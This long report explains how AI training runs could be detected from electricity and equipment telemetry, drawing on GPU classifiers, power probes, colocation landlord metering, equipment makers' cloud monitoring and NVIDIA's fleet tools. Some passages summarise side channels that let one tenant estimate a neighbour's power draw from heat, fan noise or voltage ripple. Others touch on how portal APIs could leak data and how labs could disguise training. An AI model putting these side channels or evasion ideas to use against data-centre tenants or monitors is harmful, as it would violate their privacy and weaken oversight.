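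To test the classifier, Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, built it from four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each group. They kept all windows from a run in the same group, but the data used to build the classifier could include other runs of the same program. In a stricter test on ordinary workloads, they held out one program at a time, and accuracy averaged 97.6%. When they held out one GPU model at a time, accuracy was above 99% on all nine. This result depends on building the classifier from varied hardware, since classifiers built from a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data center chips.

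This result is compatible with the simulation, where one reading a second was too slow, because the classifier doesn't need to see each iteration. It can use memory use, clock speeds and traffic, which a power meter doesn't measure. The 98.2% is for all nine readings together, and a landlord who meters an outlet has only one of them.

A meter outside the computer can at least track the power that the GPU reports. Rahman and Tajdari also recorded wall power with a smart plug during 49 runs on a desktop computer. In ordinary use, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for every watt that the GPU reported, on top of a fixed 76 watts for the rest of the machine. Individual readings were typically off by 38 watts. Tracking would be harder with a rack meter, because it measures the combined power of dozens of accelerators that may be doing different things.

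Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to be the most durable clue. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running inference on it, because calculating the weight changes takes twice as much computation as processing the text. But to use this ratio directly, an outsider would need to know how much text the accelerators had processed. The extra computation may appear as a longer job at the same power, which a meter alone can't distinguish from a longer stretch of inference.

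The jobs were also short and small. All 1,404 took about 65 hours in total, less than three minutes each on average, and none used more than eight GPUs in one server. Some of the 166 numbers describe how memory fills during the first 30 seconds, which would be of little use to someone who starts monitoring weeks into a run. Rahman and Tajdari also note that they didn't test inference services with many simultaneous users, which a data center operator would most need to tell apart from training.

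### A probe on one power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured a single H200, an NVIDIA data center accelerator, with a probe that wraps around the power cable and responds to changes in the current. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second. Of these, 680 cover 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each recorded ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training. The other 250 cover 25 non-AI conditions, including sorting, matrix multiplication and an idle chip.

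Another random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. Its 30 inputs mostly describe how the fluctuations are spread across frequency bands, and none depends on the absolute size of the current. Gargiulo and Kulp tested it only on models they had not used to build it. It was right 97% of the time, compared with 55% for labeling every recording as training.

The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the weights change. In each training step, a forward pass processes the data, a backward pass calculates corrections to the weights, and the optimizer update applies them. Inference needs only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit the optimizer update, which would explain why the chip's power fluctuates less during that phase. The power readings of the three phases differ most at frequencies below 200 cycles per second.

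Gargiulo and Kulp needed far fewer than ten million readings a second. Accuracy was still about 95% when they cut the rate 256-fold, to about 38,000. They didn't test lower rates, and the probe doesn't respond to changes slower than 34 cycles per second, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary meters.

The signature probably wouldn't reach a building's meter in any case. A chip can change its power within microseconds, but *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that power supplies smooth the current they draw, so changes in a facility's power take at least about 50 milliseconds. This smoothing leaves a one-second cycle almost intact but mostly removes fluctuations that repeat hundreds or thousands of times a second.

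The recordings were also simpler than real workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp chose settings that ensured every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. The inference recordings contain only forward passes over whole prompts, not the word-by-word generation of answers. The researchers had only one H200, so they couldn't test whether the classifier works on another chip or on thousands at once.

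Each team also tested deliberate attempts to disguise training. These lowered detection in some cases, usually while making training slower or less efficient. Only one of the three headline figures, the 98.2%, includes disguised runs.

### Measurements from larger machines

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* provides some real data from larger jobs. Researchers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies recorded processor and accelerator power ten times a second on a supercomputer with four H100s in each server. Their jobs used up to 16 servers, or 64 accelerators.

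Fine-tuning Llama 2, an older language model with 70 billion parameters, began with about three minutes of rising power. Power then fluctuated rapidly as the accelerators alternated between computing and exchanging data, with occasional periods of low activity. The size of the variation grew in proportion to the number of servers, which supports the simulation's central assumption that servers fluctuate in sync. Independent fluctuations partly cancel out, so with eight times as many servers they would grow only about 2.8-fold (the square root of eight), while synchronized ones would grow eightfold. The support is only partial because the researchers calculated the variation over the whole job, including the slow start and the pauses.

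Training an image-generating model on 16 servers produced a quite different pattern, with power swinging between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. The researchers link these swings, the most prominent feature of the job's power record, to evaluation. During evaluation, the job stops adjusting weights and runs what is effectively inference, generating test images to check its progress.

For inference, one server ran a 70-billion-parameter language model. Once requests reached 25 a second, its power leveled off at around 2.8 kilowatts, with some sudden drops. This was about 80% of the combined maximum for its processors and accelerators. A busy inference server can therefore produce a fairly flat power record, much as a training server does when a slow meter averages out its cycle.

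These readings came from sensors inside the servers, and the researchers didn't try to classify the jobs. An older study by Copos and Peisert, *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), came closest to testing an outside meter on a real rack. They put one sensor on the electricity feed of a 36-server rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded the current 120 times a second. They wanted to help supercomputer operators catch misuse, such as cryptocurrency mining. They ran 12 scientific programs 50 times each and used a random forest to identify them.

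In the best cases, the classifier was correct 97% of the time when it identified a program, and it found 95% of that program's appearances. Results varied by program and were generally modest when other jobs shared the rack. Copos and Peisert did the work between 2015 and 2017 on servers without accelerators, so their figures don't carry over to AI training. Still, their results show that readings from one meter on a rack's power feed can be used to identify particular programs, even when the rack is running more than one.

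*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) released data from 3,430 labeled deep-learning jobs on a shared, working supercomputer and invited others to classify them. Each one-minute sample holds 540 readings, or nine a second, of seven quantities that include power, temperature and memory use, and a fifth of the data is set aside for testing. These jobs are more varied than a laboratory's test programs, but the readings again come from inside the accelerators. Detailed records like these are preferable to a single summary figure because an average, median or peak is not enough by itself to characterize a program, according to *Minos* (2026), which groups supercomputer workloads by their power patterns.

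### Work that looks like training

A detector that identifies training by its regular power cycle will also detect regular cycles with other causes. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads with regular cycles and tested three classifiers on them, each set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary inference records. All three labeled at least 97% of the records from each load as training.

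Periodic inference is the most worrying of the five for anyone reading a real power log. In the simulation, the inference load rose and fell by half about once a second. A similar pattern could appear on servers that only process incoming prompts under constant demand, or in bulk jobs that run a model over a large set of test questions. Like training, both repeat the same sequence of computing and transferring data. A non-AI program that alternates between heavy and light work had the same effect.

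Power controllers can oscillate too. On a real A100, Kimpson and colleagues found a fluctuation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second that came from the card's power management. It appeared whenever the load varied, but not when the card was idle or under constant load. The simulated version is probably too pessimistic for a large site, because it makes the whole load oscillate together, while real controllers would mostly act independently. The swings of 10,000 independent controllers add up to about 100 times the swing of one, compared with 10,000 times for the same number of synchronized accelerators.

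Another simulated load performs every step of training and then discards the result. Nobody has much reason to run it, but it shows that even with a better meter, a detector that works from power alone can't distinguish two activities that draw power in exactly the same way. The optimizer update that Gargiulo and Kulp rely on doesn't help here, because the simulated load performs that update too.

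Rahman and Tajdari met a related problem when they tried to recognize training from measurements inside the chip. They used arithmetic intensity, the amount of calculation per byte of data moved to or from memory. On one H100, 101 of 286 non-training configurations (35%) fell within the range typical of training, including image classifiers running on large batches and language models processing prompts. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier therefore relies on how the readings change over time.

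Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms over a long period of monitoring. A rate of 1% per five-minute window means about three a day at a site that never trains anything. Kimpson and colleagues reduce the number by combining all of a day's windows into one decision, which gave 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. Rahman and Tajdari's 3.1% rate would mean almost 90 false alarms per accelerator per day if the errors were spread evenly over half-minute windows. But a few kinds of work probably cause most of the errors, and someone who knows the site could learn to recognize them.

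Kimpson and colleagues suggest something similar for site meters. Gravitational-wave observatories keep lists of the frequencies at which their own equipment vibrates, and discard signals that match. An inspector with access to a data center's hardware could compile such a list for it. A utility with only the meter readings would find this much harder.

### The same places in ordinary records

The table compares each experiment with the records that people usually keep at the same point in the power supply.

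| Place of measurement | Experiment | Readings in the experiment | Ordinary record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Kimpson and colleagues | 20 a second; at least 2 needed | One a second in grid control systems, according to Chaudhary and colleagues |
| Rack feed | Copos and Peisert | 120 a second | One every 5 to 10 minutes, as Sunbird recommends for large fleets |
| Inside the accelerator | Rahman and Tajdari | 1 a second, of nine quantities | One every 30 seconds, NVIDIA's default |
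| Accelerator's power cable | Gargiulo and Kulp | 10 million a second | None |

None of the ordinary records takes readings as often as Rahman and Tajdari's experiment did. At NVIDIA's default interval, their 30-second window would contain a single reading. Meta's rack log is unusually detailed, with a one-second average every few seconds, but a training run's power cycle would have to last around ten seconds to show up in it reliably.

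Grid control systems, which take one reading a second, come closest, and Chaudhary and colleagues tested what an operator could do with those readings. They assume that a single training job spans several data centers, so that power at different substations rises and falls together. Their method calculates the fraction of the total variation that follows one common pattern. With three substations, this fraction is one-third if the loads are unrelated and 1 if they move exactly together.

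In an 800-second simulation of three sites of 200 to 250 megawatts, the method raised an alarm in 52% of the windows with synchronized load and 21% of the windows without. Cooling contributed to the false alarms because each simulated site had a 20-second cooling cycle, which raised the usual score from one-third to about 0.52 even when the computing wasn't synchronized. The test may also overstate the method's accuracy, because Chaudhary and colleagues used correlations in the same data to decide which windows were synchronized. An alarm would show only that the sites' loads changed together, whatever the reason.

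Less frequent power readings give weaker hints about the workload. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) observes that training looks like a large and fairly steady industrial load at hourly resolution. A daily rhythm is also poor evidence of inference. The National Laboratory of the Rockies simulated a year of operation minute by minute to test whether inference follows users' waking hours. Power at the simulated inference site climbed after 9 in the morning and fell after 10 at night, but a site running training and fine-tuning jobs also had a daily rhythm, because people submit more jobs during the day. Both rhythms became much fainter when the sites were busy 80% of the time.

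Pauses may be a clearer sign of training. Accelerators can stop together while the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes scheduled interruptions in which a facility's power falls from nearly full to 20 to 25% within seconds and recovers just as fast. A 20-second pause of this kind would lower a one-minute average by about a quarter. Regular dips of that size would stand out in many building logs, although none of these studies tested whether such dips reliably identify training.

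Some sites may soon have faster meters for reasons unrelated to AI policy. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, the American utility Southern Company now limits how much a facility's power may fluctuate at its grid connection. The limit is 10 megawatts for fluctuations between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, and 2.5 megawatts for those between 5 and 55. Every training cycle in these studies falls in the lower range. Checking compliance over both ranges takes more than 110 readings a second, far above the minimum that Kimpson and colleagues found. A 40-megawatt computing load that drops by 30% in every iteration swings by 12 megawatts, so large training sites may have to smooth their power to stay within the limit. Smoothing with batteries or dummy work would also weaken the cycle that the new meters could record.

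## Shared data centers: what the landlord and neighboring tenants can see

A colocation landlord meters each tenant's circuits separately, usually with a reading every 15 minutes. That is far too infrequent to show a training cycle, but if a shared building's load jumps by five megawatts, the landlord can see which tenant caused it, while the utility can only guess.

### How a landlord meters its tenants

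At Equinix, power reaches each cabinet through redundant pairs of circuits. The contract limits a tenant's total draw across all of them, and Equinix calls this limit the draw cap. It is measured in kilovolt-amperes (kVA), which is voltage multiplied by current. A busy modern server's draw in kVA is close to its power in kilowatts because a circuit in its power supply keeps the two nearly equal.

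Equinix's *Power Consumption Report Column Definitions* describes the daily usage record. A meter in the electrical panel measures each circuit, unless a separate billing meter covers it. Readings come every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. For each cage (a fenced area for one tenant) or cabinet, the record lists the day's average reading, highest reading and total energy use. It can also break energy use down by circuit.

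Landlords also use the meters to protect the shared supply. They typically sell about 20% more capacity than their equipment can deliver, because tenants rarely all peak at once, according to *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017). To prevent overloads, landlords monitor each tenant and commonly limit normal use to about 80% of the capacity the tenant pays for. Under Equinix's *Space and Power* (2026), a tenant that exceeds its draw cap gets an email, a call from its account team and extra charges. Sales staff as well as engineers could therefore notice an unexpectedly large training run.

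A landlord can estimate the size of a run more accurately than someone who has only the site meter. Circuit meters leave out the building's chillers and pumps, so the landlord doesn't need to assume a PUE. The landlord also has to plan power and cooling for each rack, and so probably knows which accelerators the rack holds. In the earlier example of a 48-megawatt load, knowing the number and type of accelerators would leave utilization as the only uncertain figure and narrow the estimate from 0.5–2.4 × 10²⁶ operations to about 0.7–1.5 × 10²⁶.

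### What the customer portal shows

Tenants can see much of the same record through Equinix's Smart View portal. *Power Draw Data* describes a page that shows current draw as a share of the contracted limit, for the whole site or for one cage, cabinet or circuit. The page graphs this figure every 15 minutes and compares the latest seven-day peak with the peaks from a day, a week, a month and a quarter earlier, so a user could spot the start of a large run without calculating anything.

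The portal keeps data for up to 12 months, but Equinix's *About Smart View* invites customers to request older data. Equinix evidently keeps some copies for longer.

Tenants can also have Equinix send the readings to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, or to a web address they supply. An older Equinix developer page, *Near Real-Time Feeds*, shows a sample power message. It lists the circuit's power and contracted limit, the customer's name, the account number, the cage, the cabinet and the time of the week's highest reading. A single leaked message would reveal who was using the cabinet and how much power it drew.

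Digital Realty, another large landlord, provides current values for individual devices. The sample response in its *DCIM-v2 2.0.1* shows a PDU carrying 53 kVA, with a rating of 300. A program would have to request these values repeatedly and save them to build a history.

These readings are much too infrequent for the detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed. Equinix describes its circuit readings as instantaneous, so some would be taken while a training run was computing and others while it was exchanging data. Variation among the readings might show that power was fluctuating, but not how fast. The portal can date a run to within about 15 minutes and show which racks it occupies, but it can't reliably show that the work is training.

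### Who can read one tenant's record

The landlord's engineers, billing staff and account managers all have reasons to look at a tenant's power and cooling data. Contractors who maintain the meters or the building management system (BMS) may be able to read the same data at the source, and equipment makers may receive some of it through their own cloud services.

The tenant's administrators decide which users can see its data. Equinix's *Managing User Permissions* lists separate permissions for Smart View, the power consumption report and billing records. An accountant with access only to the consumption report would still see each cabinet's daily energy use, which is enough to tell when a 70-day run started. Administrators can also copy one user's permissions to many others, which can give a whole department more access than it needs.

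The administrator may not work for the tenant, since Equinix's *Roles in the Customer Portal* allows resellers to hold administrator roles. The guidance strongly recommends multi-factor authentication, a login that requires more than a password, but leaves the tenant to turn it on.

Other tenants should see none of this data. Equinix sends power readings only to users with access to the account that owns the circuit. This separation depends on an accurate list of who owns each circuit. EcoStruxure IT's *Tenant Portal Guide for Tenants* describes a system in which the landlord sets up each tenant's portal with the data relevant to that tenant. If the landlord assigned a rack to the wrong customer, the rack's readings could appear in that customer's portal.

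The software interfaces need a similar check. A request to Digital Realty includes the customer's account number and up to 220 device numbers. The server must confirm that every device listed belongs to that account. If it checked only the login, a tenant could read a neighbor's meter by changing a device number. Nothing suggests that Digital Realty or Equinix has this flaw, but it is common in web software.

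### Shared readings in a tenant's own portal

Even when accounts are perfectly separated, a tenant can see some readings that depend on its neighbors. For shared buildings, Equinix's *Available Data Points* leaves out the total power of the generators, the PDUs and the uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), whose batteries carry the load until the generators start. Only a tenant with the equipment to itself can get those totals.

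Tenants in shared buildings can, however, get two figures that depend on the totals. Equinix's *Subscription API Tag Point Definitions* defines one as how long the UPS batteries would last at the present load, and the other as how many hours the generators could run at the site's current load. If the generators had enough fuel for 48 hours and the load rose by 20%, the second figure would drop to 40, assuming fuel use rose in proportion. A tenant that knew its own load hadn't changed could attribute the drop to its neighbors. According to Equinix's *Electrical Data*, tenants can also chart individual readings from the electrical equipment that serves them over a day, a week or a month.

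This method would be rough, because generators don't burn fuel in exact proportion to load and a fuel delivery would also change the figure. The battery estimate may reveal more, because it covers only the equipment connected to one UPS rather than the whole site.

Coolant readings could be more precise. Equinix's list for shared buildings includes the flow rate and the supply and return temperatures of coolant distribution units (CDUs). If two tenants shared a CDU and Equinix gave them both the CDU's readings, each could calculate the combined heat and subtract its own to find the other's.

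Air temperature is probably the weakest clue, because the cooling system works to keep it steady. Equinix's *Environmental Data* describes a median temperature for each cooling zone, which every tenant in the zone can see. It is calculated from sensors that include some in the hot-air returns. *Power API interval queries*, a 2020 thread on Equinix's customer forum, gives an interval of 60 minutes for temperature and 15 minutes for power.

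### Estimating a neighbor's load from heat, noise and voltage

In 2017 and 2018, Mohammad Islam, Shaolei Ren and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, tested whether a tenant could track its neighbors' power use without the landlord's meters. They worried that a malicious tenant could use this knowledge to overload a shared supply. Each method they tested estimated the combined load of the neighbors on the same supply, and they measured how often it detected periods of high load. The experiments predate today's AI data centers and are mainly of historical interest.

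The 2017 experiment used heat to estimate neighboring tenants' power use. In a room that doesn't separate hot and cold air, some of the hot air leaving one server travels a few meters and enters another. Islam and colleagues assumed a tenant with temperature sensors at its own servers' air inlets and a rough model of the room's airflow. A Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate with each new measurement, then estimated the neighbors' power from the temperatures. The airflow model was necessary because a nearby rack warms the sensors more than a distant one, so a high temperature alone doesn't mean a high total load.

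In *Why Some Like It Loud* (2018), Islam, Yang and colleagues used fan noise to detect when a data center's total load was high. Servers that draw more power run hotter, so their fans spin faster and make more noise. The researchers put microphones on the tenant's own racks in a working data center and filtered out the lower-pitched noise of the air conditioning. They then separated the remaining sound into a few sources, each corresponding to a group of racks whose fans sped up and slowed down together. Sustained high noise from most of the groups indicated a high total load.

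The voltage method was faster. Server power supplies contain a circuit that switches on and off 40,000 to 100,000 times a second, leaving a small ripple in the voltage of the shared wiring. The ripple grows as a server draws more power, and it is easy to separate from the grid's voltage because that alternates only 50 or 60 times a second. Islam and Ren (2018), in *Ohm's Law in Data Centers*, measured the ripple from inside the power supply of one of the tenant's own servers. In their small prototype, the resulting estimate of the neighbors' power had a correlation above 0.90 with the actual power (1 would be a perfect match).

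| Clue | What the tenant measured | Delay | High-load periods recognized | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Air temperature at its own servers | A minute or more | 54% | 53% |
| Fan noise | Sound at its own racks | A minute or more | 54% | 48% |
| Voltage ripple | Voltage inside its own power supply | About a second | 64% | 50% |

About half of the alarms were false with every method. The results aren't strictly comparable because the setups differed, and the voltage test limited how often the tenant could act. Without that limit, the voltage method detected more than 80% of the high-load periods.

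A large training run can raise the load for weeks, while the researchers were trying to catch peaks lasting minutes, so a neighbor looking for a run would have more time to average out poor estimates. But the neighbor would still see only a combined load, and would have to convert temperature, noise or ripple into kilowatts before estimating the number of accelerators.

Recognizing training would be harder still. If each voltage estimate uses about a second of data, as the delay suggests, it would blur a one-second training cycle much as a one-second power average does. A tenant could analyze shorter stretches because the sensor takes at least 200,000 readings a second. The estimates would probably be noisier, though Islam and Ren didn't test this.

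### What has changed in rooms full of accelerators

Heat and noise should reveal less in a modern AI hall. The heat method works only where hot air can drift between racks, and Islam and colleagues noted in 2018 that barriers to prevent this were becoming more common. Both methods also have a range of only 5 to 10 meters. Liquid cooling weakens them further, because a neighbor would have less hot air and fan noise to measure. *Cooling Matters* (2025), which compares air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers with the same H100 accelerators, explains that liquid cooling shifts work from the servers' own fans to a central chilled-water system.

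Voltage ripple comes from the power supplies, so changing the cooling wouldn't remove it. The wiring layout might matter more. Islam and Ren describe PDUs in large shared data centers with capacities of 40 to 200 kilowatts, each feeding several tenants. A single AI rack can now draw up to 200 kilowatts, which would leave no capacity for another tenant on the same PDU. A tenant elsewhere in the building might still detect the ripple, but it would be mixed with ripple from much more equipment.

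Later research offers little direct evidence about shared data centers. *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power* (2020) uses a neural network to sort server power into four levels from fan noise, but its recordings come from a server room at the same university. Researchers have also proposed that landlords use voltage ripple, measured by one sensor at a power distribution unit (PDU), to estimate the power of every server connected to that unit. A landlord could then see the power use of individual servers in a rack without access to the tenant's equipment.

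Newer experiments mostly measure power much closer to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp needed a probe on the accelerator's power cable, which a neighbor in another cage can't reach. Customers who share a chip have closer access. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a program confined to one slice of an A100 could read the whole chip's power draw through NVIDIA's monitoring software.

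For a tenant with its own racks, limiting the portal to people who need it would keep everyone else from seeing the precise record, which includes the customer's name and circuit number. Neighbors could still measure the ripple in the wiring and the heat in a shared coolant loop, but these would give only a poor estimate of everyone's combined load. That estimate is much less useful than the portal unless one tenant dominates the supply.

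### A few racks or a whole building

A tenant with a few racks is hard to detect from outside the building. Ten racks of GB200s would draw about 1.3 megawatts, roughly 4% of a 30-megawatt site. If warm weather raised that site's PUE from 1.20 to 1.25, the extra cooling would draw nearly as much power, so the utility would struggle to notice the tenant's run. The landlord's circuit meters would record the run clearly.

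A tenant that leases a whole building shares its power supply with no one, so the experiments with heat, noise and voltage hardly apply. It can also get the totals that Equinix withholds in shared buildings. But every meter in the building then measures only that tenant's activity, including the utility's reading, the generators' fuel estimate and the temperature of the chilled water. Anyone who has these readings and learns the tenant's name can interpret them. With only one customer in the building, hiding which customer a circuit belongs to would achieve little.

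The largest training runs are much closer to this case. The 40 megawatts of computing equipment in the earlier example would fill about 300 GB200 racks, enough to occupy a whole hall or building. For a run of that size, the landlord's and utility's records matter far more than anything a neighbor could measure. Neighbors are a more realistic concern for smaller jobs, such as fine-tuning a model on a few racks.

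## Equipment makers' cloud monitoring services

A lab that leases a whole building shares it with no other tenants, but the makers of its power and cooling equipment may still receive readings from inside. Many of them sell monitoring services that copy data from a customer's equipment to the maker's cloud. According to Converge Digest (2026), NVIDIA released a service of this kind for accelerators, Fleet Intelligence, in May 2026. NVIDIA's Mission Control instead runs inside the customer's data center, where it links computing job scheduling to the building's power and cooling systems.

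### What leaves the site

Schneider Electric makes backup power supplies, PDUs and cooling equipment. Its *Explore DCIM software solutions* lists two monitoring products that differ mainly in where the data goes. IT Expert runs in the cloud and gets its readings through a gateway on the customer's site, while Data Center Expert runs on the customer's premises.

The gateway polls each device every five minutes by default, according to Schneider Electric's *How often does the Gateway poll monitored devices?*, and customers can choose up to 25 devices to poll every minute. That can be enough to track a site's whole load, because all of it passes through the main electrical panels, and a site may have fewer than 25 of them.

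Polling every five minutes would show roughly when a training run started and ended, and might also show its pauses. Suppose 300 racks, each with its own meter, pause training for 20 seconds to save a copy of the model. If each poll returns the power at that instant and the gateway spreads its polls evenly over the five minutes, it would poll about 20 of the racks during the pause and record unusually low power for each.

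EcoStruxure IT collects readings, alarms, and each device's location and age. It doesn't read server files or network traffic. Schneider Electric encrypts the data, limits which employees can access it, and requires multi-factor authentication for every login.

A Schneider Electric building management system (BMS) can also send diagnostics to the company or its service providers, according to *Terms of Diagnostics Data Collection in EcoStruxure™ Building Operation*. The company's Asset Advisor service collects current and voltage from electrical equipment. Schneider Electric also records which load each piece of equipment serves, and those records could link a reading to a particular hall.

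Vertiv, another large maker of power and cooling equipment, has engineers who monitor customers' equipment remotely from service centers around the world, according to Vertiv's *LIFE Services*. The *LIFE Services FAQ* describes a routine message that the equipment usually sends once a day, plus an emergency message when something needs service. If the daily message contained only current values, it would date the start of a run to within a day. If it contained stored readings from the whole day, it could reveal as much as Schneider Electric's five-minute polling.

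Vertiv's newer service, Next Predict, looks for early signs of failure in equipment including batteries and liquid-cooling parts. ITWeb's *Vertiv announces new AI-powered predictive maintenance service for modern data centres* (2026) describes continuous analysis of operating conditions, which probably needs readings far more often than once a day. The announcement doesn't specify where Vertiv stores these readings or whether it combines data from different customers. Trane (2026), which makes chillers and other cooling equipment, is more specific about its own remote service, Trane Connect.

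| Service | What it sends | How often | Where the data goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider Electric's IT Expert | Sensor readings, alarms, device location and age | Polled every 5 minutes by default | Microsoft's cloud in the United States |
| Vertiv's LIFE Services | Alarms, events, operating readings | Usually once a day, emergencies as they occur | Vertiv's data center in the United States |
| Trane Connect | Cooling equipment data | Every 5 to 15 minutes, alarms immediately | Trane's cloud |
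| NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence | Chip power, temperature, use, errors, configuration | Near real time | NVIDIA's cloud |

IT Expert's storage location may be changing. Schneider Electric planned to offer more regional storage this year to meet local legal requirements (*EcoStruxure™ IT solutions deliver on vision*, 2026).

### Pooled data and the cost of leaving

Schneider Electric pools customers' data so each can compare its site with others worldwide. Under the company's *EcoStruxure IT Cloud-based Services Terms & Conditions* (2019), which newer terms may have replaced, customers keep ownership of their data but grant Schneider Electric a perpetual, irrevocable license to use it to run and improve the service. The company can extend that license to its subcontractors.

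Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure IT SmartConnect Web Portal Service* (2023), which covers a separate portal for backup power supplies, includes a license that also covers developing new products, forecasting revenue and finding sales opportunities with the customer. Under this license, a salesperson could check whether a customer's load was growing. Customers can object in writing to the product-development and sales uses, but not to the others.

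Schneider Electric promises to de-identify the data it uses for product development. That probably protects an ordinary office server room, which looks like thousands of others. It would give less protection to a site with 40 megawatts of accelerators, because few sites are that large and Epoch AI's public database already lists many of them. Someone with the pooled data could compare a site's size, location and start date with that list.

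Under Schneider Electric's 2019 terms, a device's history stays in the cloud after the device is disconnected. A customer who can't delete it through the platform has to ask the company and agree on conditions, which may include a fee. After closing an account, the customer has 30 days to ask for the data to be removed. After that, the company can delete whatever remains, or remove the customer's identity and keep the rest for statistics and product improvement.

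Keeping the data on site from the start is easier. Schneider Electric's *Discover EcoStuxure™ IT Data Centre Expert* describes a system that runs entirely in the customer's local environment. It can monitor liquid cooling, and Schneider Electric expected a single server to handle up to 4,000 devices by the end of 2026. The customer has to maintain that server and do without IT Expert's comparisons with other sites and its planned automatic anomaly detection. These seem like small drawbacks for a lab with its own engineers.

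### How Mission Control connects jobs to the building

NVIDIA sells Mission Control as one system for running a large cluster, from scheduling jobs to managing power and cooling. A scheduler decides which servers each job gets and when it starts. *NVIDIA Mission Control*, an unofficial wiki, lists Slurm, long used on supercomputers, and Run:ai, which NVIDIA owns, as schedulers the product supports.

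Coolant leaks are the clearest reason to connect a job scheduler to a building's power and cooling controls. If a rack leaks, someone has to stop the jobs there, cut the power and close the valves, and traditionally no single system controls all three. NVIDIA (2026) describes policies that base the response on the leak's location and the number of devices affected, with templates for anything from one device to a whole building.

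In NVIDIA's setup instructions, Mission Control subscribes to a message broker that the customer runs as part of the BMS. If the BMS detects a leak in a rack, it trips the rack's circuit breakers, closes its coolant valves and alerts Mission Control. If Mission Control detects the leak first, it shuts off the power supply inside the rack and alerts the BMS, which then trips the breakers and closes the valves.

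The building's and the cluster's systems must identify each rack the same way, so NVIDIA has the building contractor and the cluster's administrators agree on a permanent identifier for each rack before the site goes live. If the identifiers did not match, the software could not reliably isolate a leaking rack or optimize its power.

### When a reading arrives with a job's name

The shared rack identifier also makes it easy to combine job records with building records. A Slurm job record normally includes the job's name, its owner, the servers it used, and its start and end times. The cluster's inventory shows which rack holds each server, and the building's log shows how much power that rack drew at any moment. Matching these records by rack and time links the power reading to the job's name.

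Suppose a job named "pretrain-large" runs on 300 racks for 70 days. The building's log alone would show a long plateau without its cause. Adding the job record would identify the plateau as a training run and show when it began and how many accelerators it used. Even readings taken every five minutes would then be enough, because an outsider would no longer have to infer these facts from the one-second training cycle.

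The combination also settles several questions that a power log does not. It distinguishes one 70-day run from hundreds of experiments queued back to back. It can also show that a load resembling customer traffic was the text-generation half of reinforcement learning, and how often the job failed and restarted. It would not reveal the run's utilization, so the total number of operations would still be uncertain.

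A lab can label its jobs with code names to hide their purpose, but a record of one job holding 300 racks for ten weeks would still be hard to explain as anything except a major run.

The setup instructions place both ends of the connection in the customer's data center, and the arrangement does not imply that Mission Control sends the combined record to NVIDIA. The risk comes from gathering the two records where more people can read or copy them. Mission Control can feed building readings into Prometheus and Grafana, widely used programs for storing and charting measurements, and engineers often open such dashboards to a whole team. An outside contractor with a login, or anyone who obtained a backup, might get both records.

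In a shared data center, the direction of the data also affects who can match building readings to jobs. Equinix's link sends building readings to the tenant's Mission Control, so they are combined with job records on the tenant's side. The messages NVIDIA defines for the return path carry requests to the BMS, such as isolating a rack or changing a coolant temperature, and don't include job names. A landlord would learn from them that a rack had leaked, but not what it had been computing.

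Other makers are also connecting building and computing data. Schneider Electric planned to link its IT Advisor planning software with HPE and Dell servers during 2026, so that it could monitor both the building and the computers. Its announcement doesn't mention job records, so the link would combine less data than Mission Control can.

### What NVIDIA's fleet service collects

Fleet Intelligence uses a small program, or agent, that the customer installs on each server to stream readings to a portal in NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA says the readings cover power, temperature, chip use, memory and network health, errors and software configuration. The portal shows current use across a customer's whole fleet, with servers grouped by site, and graphs past power and temperature. TechSpot reports that it also shows the accelerators' physical locations.

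NVIDIA doesn't list job records among the service's data, and the service works with any scheduler. It can still reveal more than a building's meters. Its readings come from individual chips, so nobody has to guess the hardware model or subtract the power used for cooling. A sudden rise in use across thousands of chips would directly reveal a run's timing and scale. Rahman and Tajdari used several of the same readings to recognize training, but they took theirs every second, and NVIDIA doesn't say how often the service takes its own.

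As NVIDIA describes it, its service pools customers' data more narrowly than Schneider Electric's does. NVIDIA gathers anonymous signals about faults and errors from all installations and plans to use them to predict failures. It doesn't mention comparing customers' power use.

An operator who opts out by not installing the agent loses the hosted portal and any failure predictions NVIDIA later adds to it. The loss is limited because the agent's code is public and the agent gets its readings from other NVIDIA and open-source tools, which an operator can use to build a private dashboard. The service is free, so opting out saves no money.

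The lab that trains a model may not decide whether the monitoring agent is installed. NVIDIA offers the service to owners and operators of accelerators as well as to cloud tenants, and two of its early users, Lambda and IREN, rent out computing power. A cloud company that manages the software on its servers could probably install the agent itself. A lab renting those servers would have to ask the company about the agent or address it in the contract.

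### Objections to chip makers' telemetry

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, which heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* describes as a version of the H100 modified for the Chinese market. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the regulator's charge that NVIDIA's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology." The regulator attributed the claim to unnamed American AI experts.

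Meanwhile, some American legislators wanted chips to include tracking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* links NVIDIA's response to both the Chinese summons and the proposed US Chip Security Act. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA denied that its chips had hidden controls, argued that they never should, and called such controls a gift to hackers.

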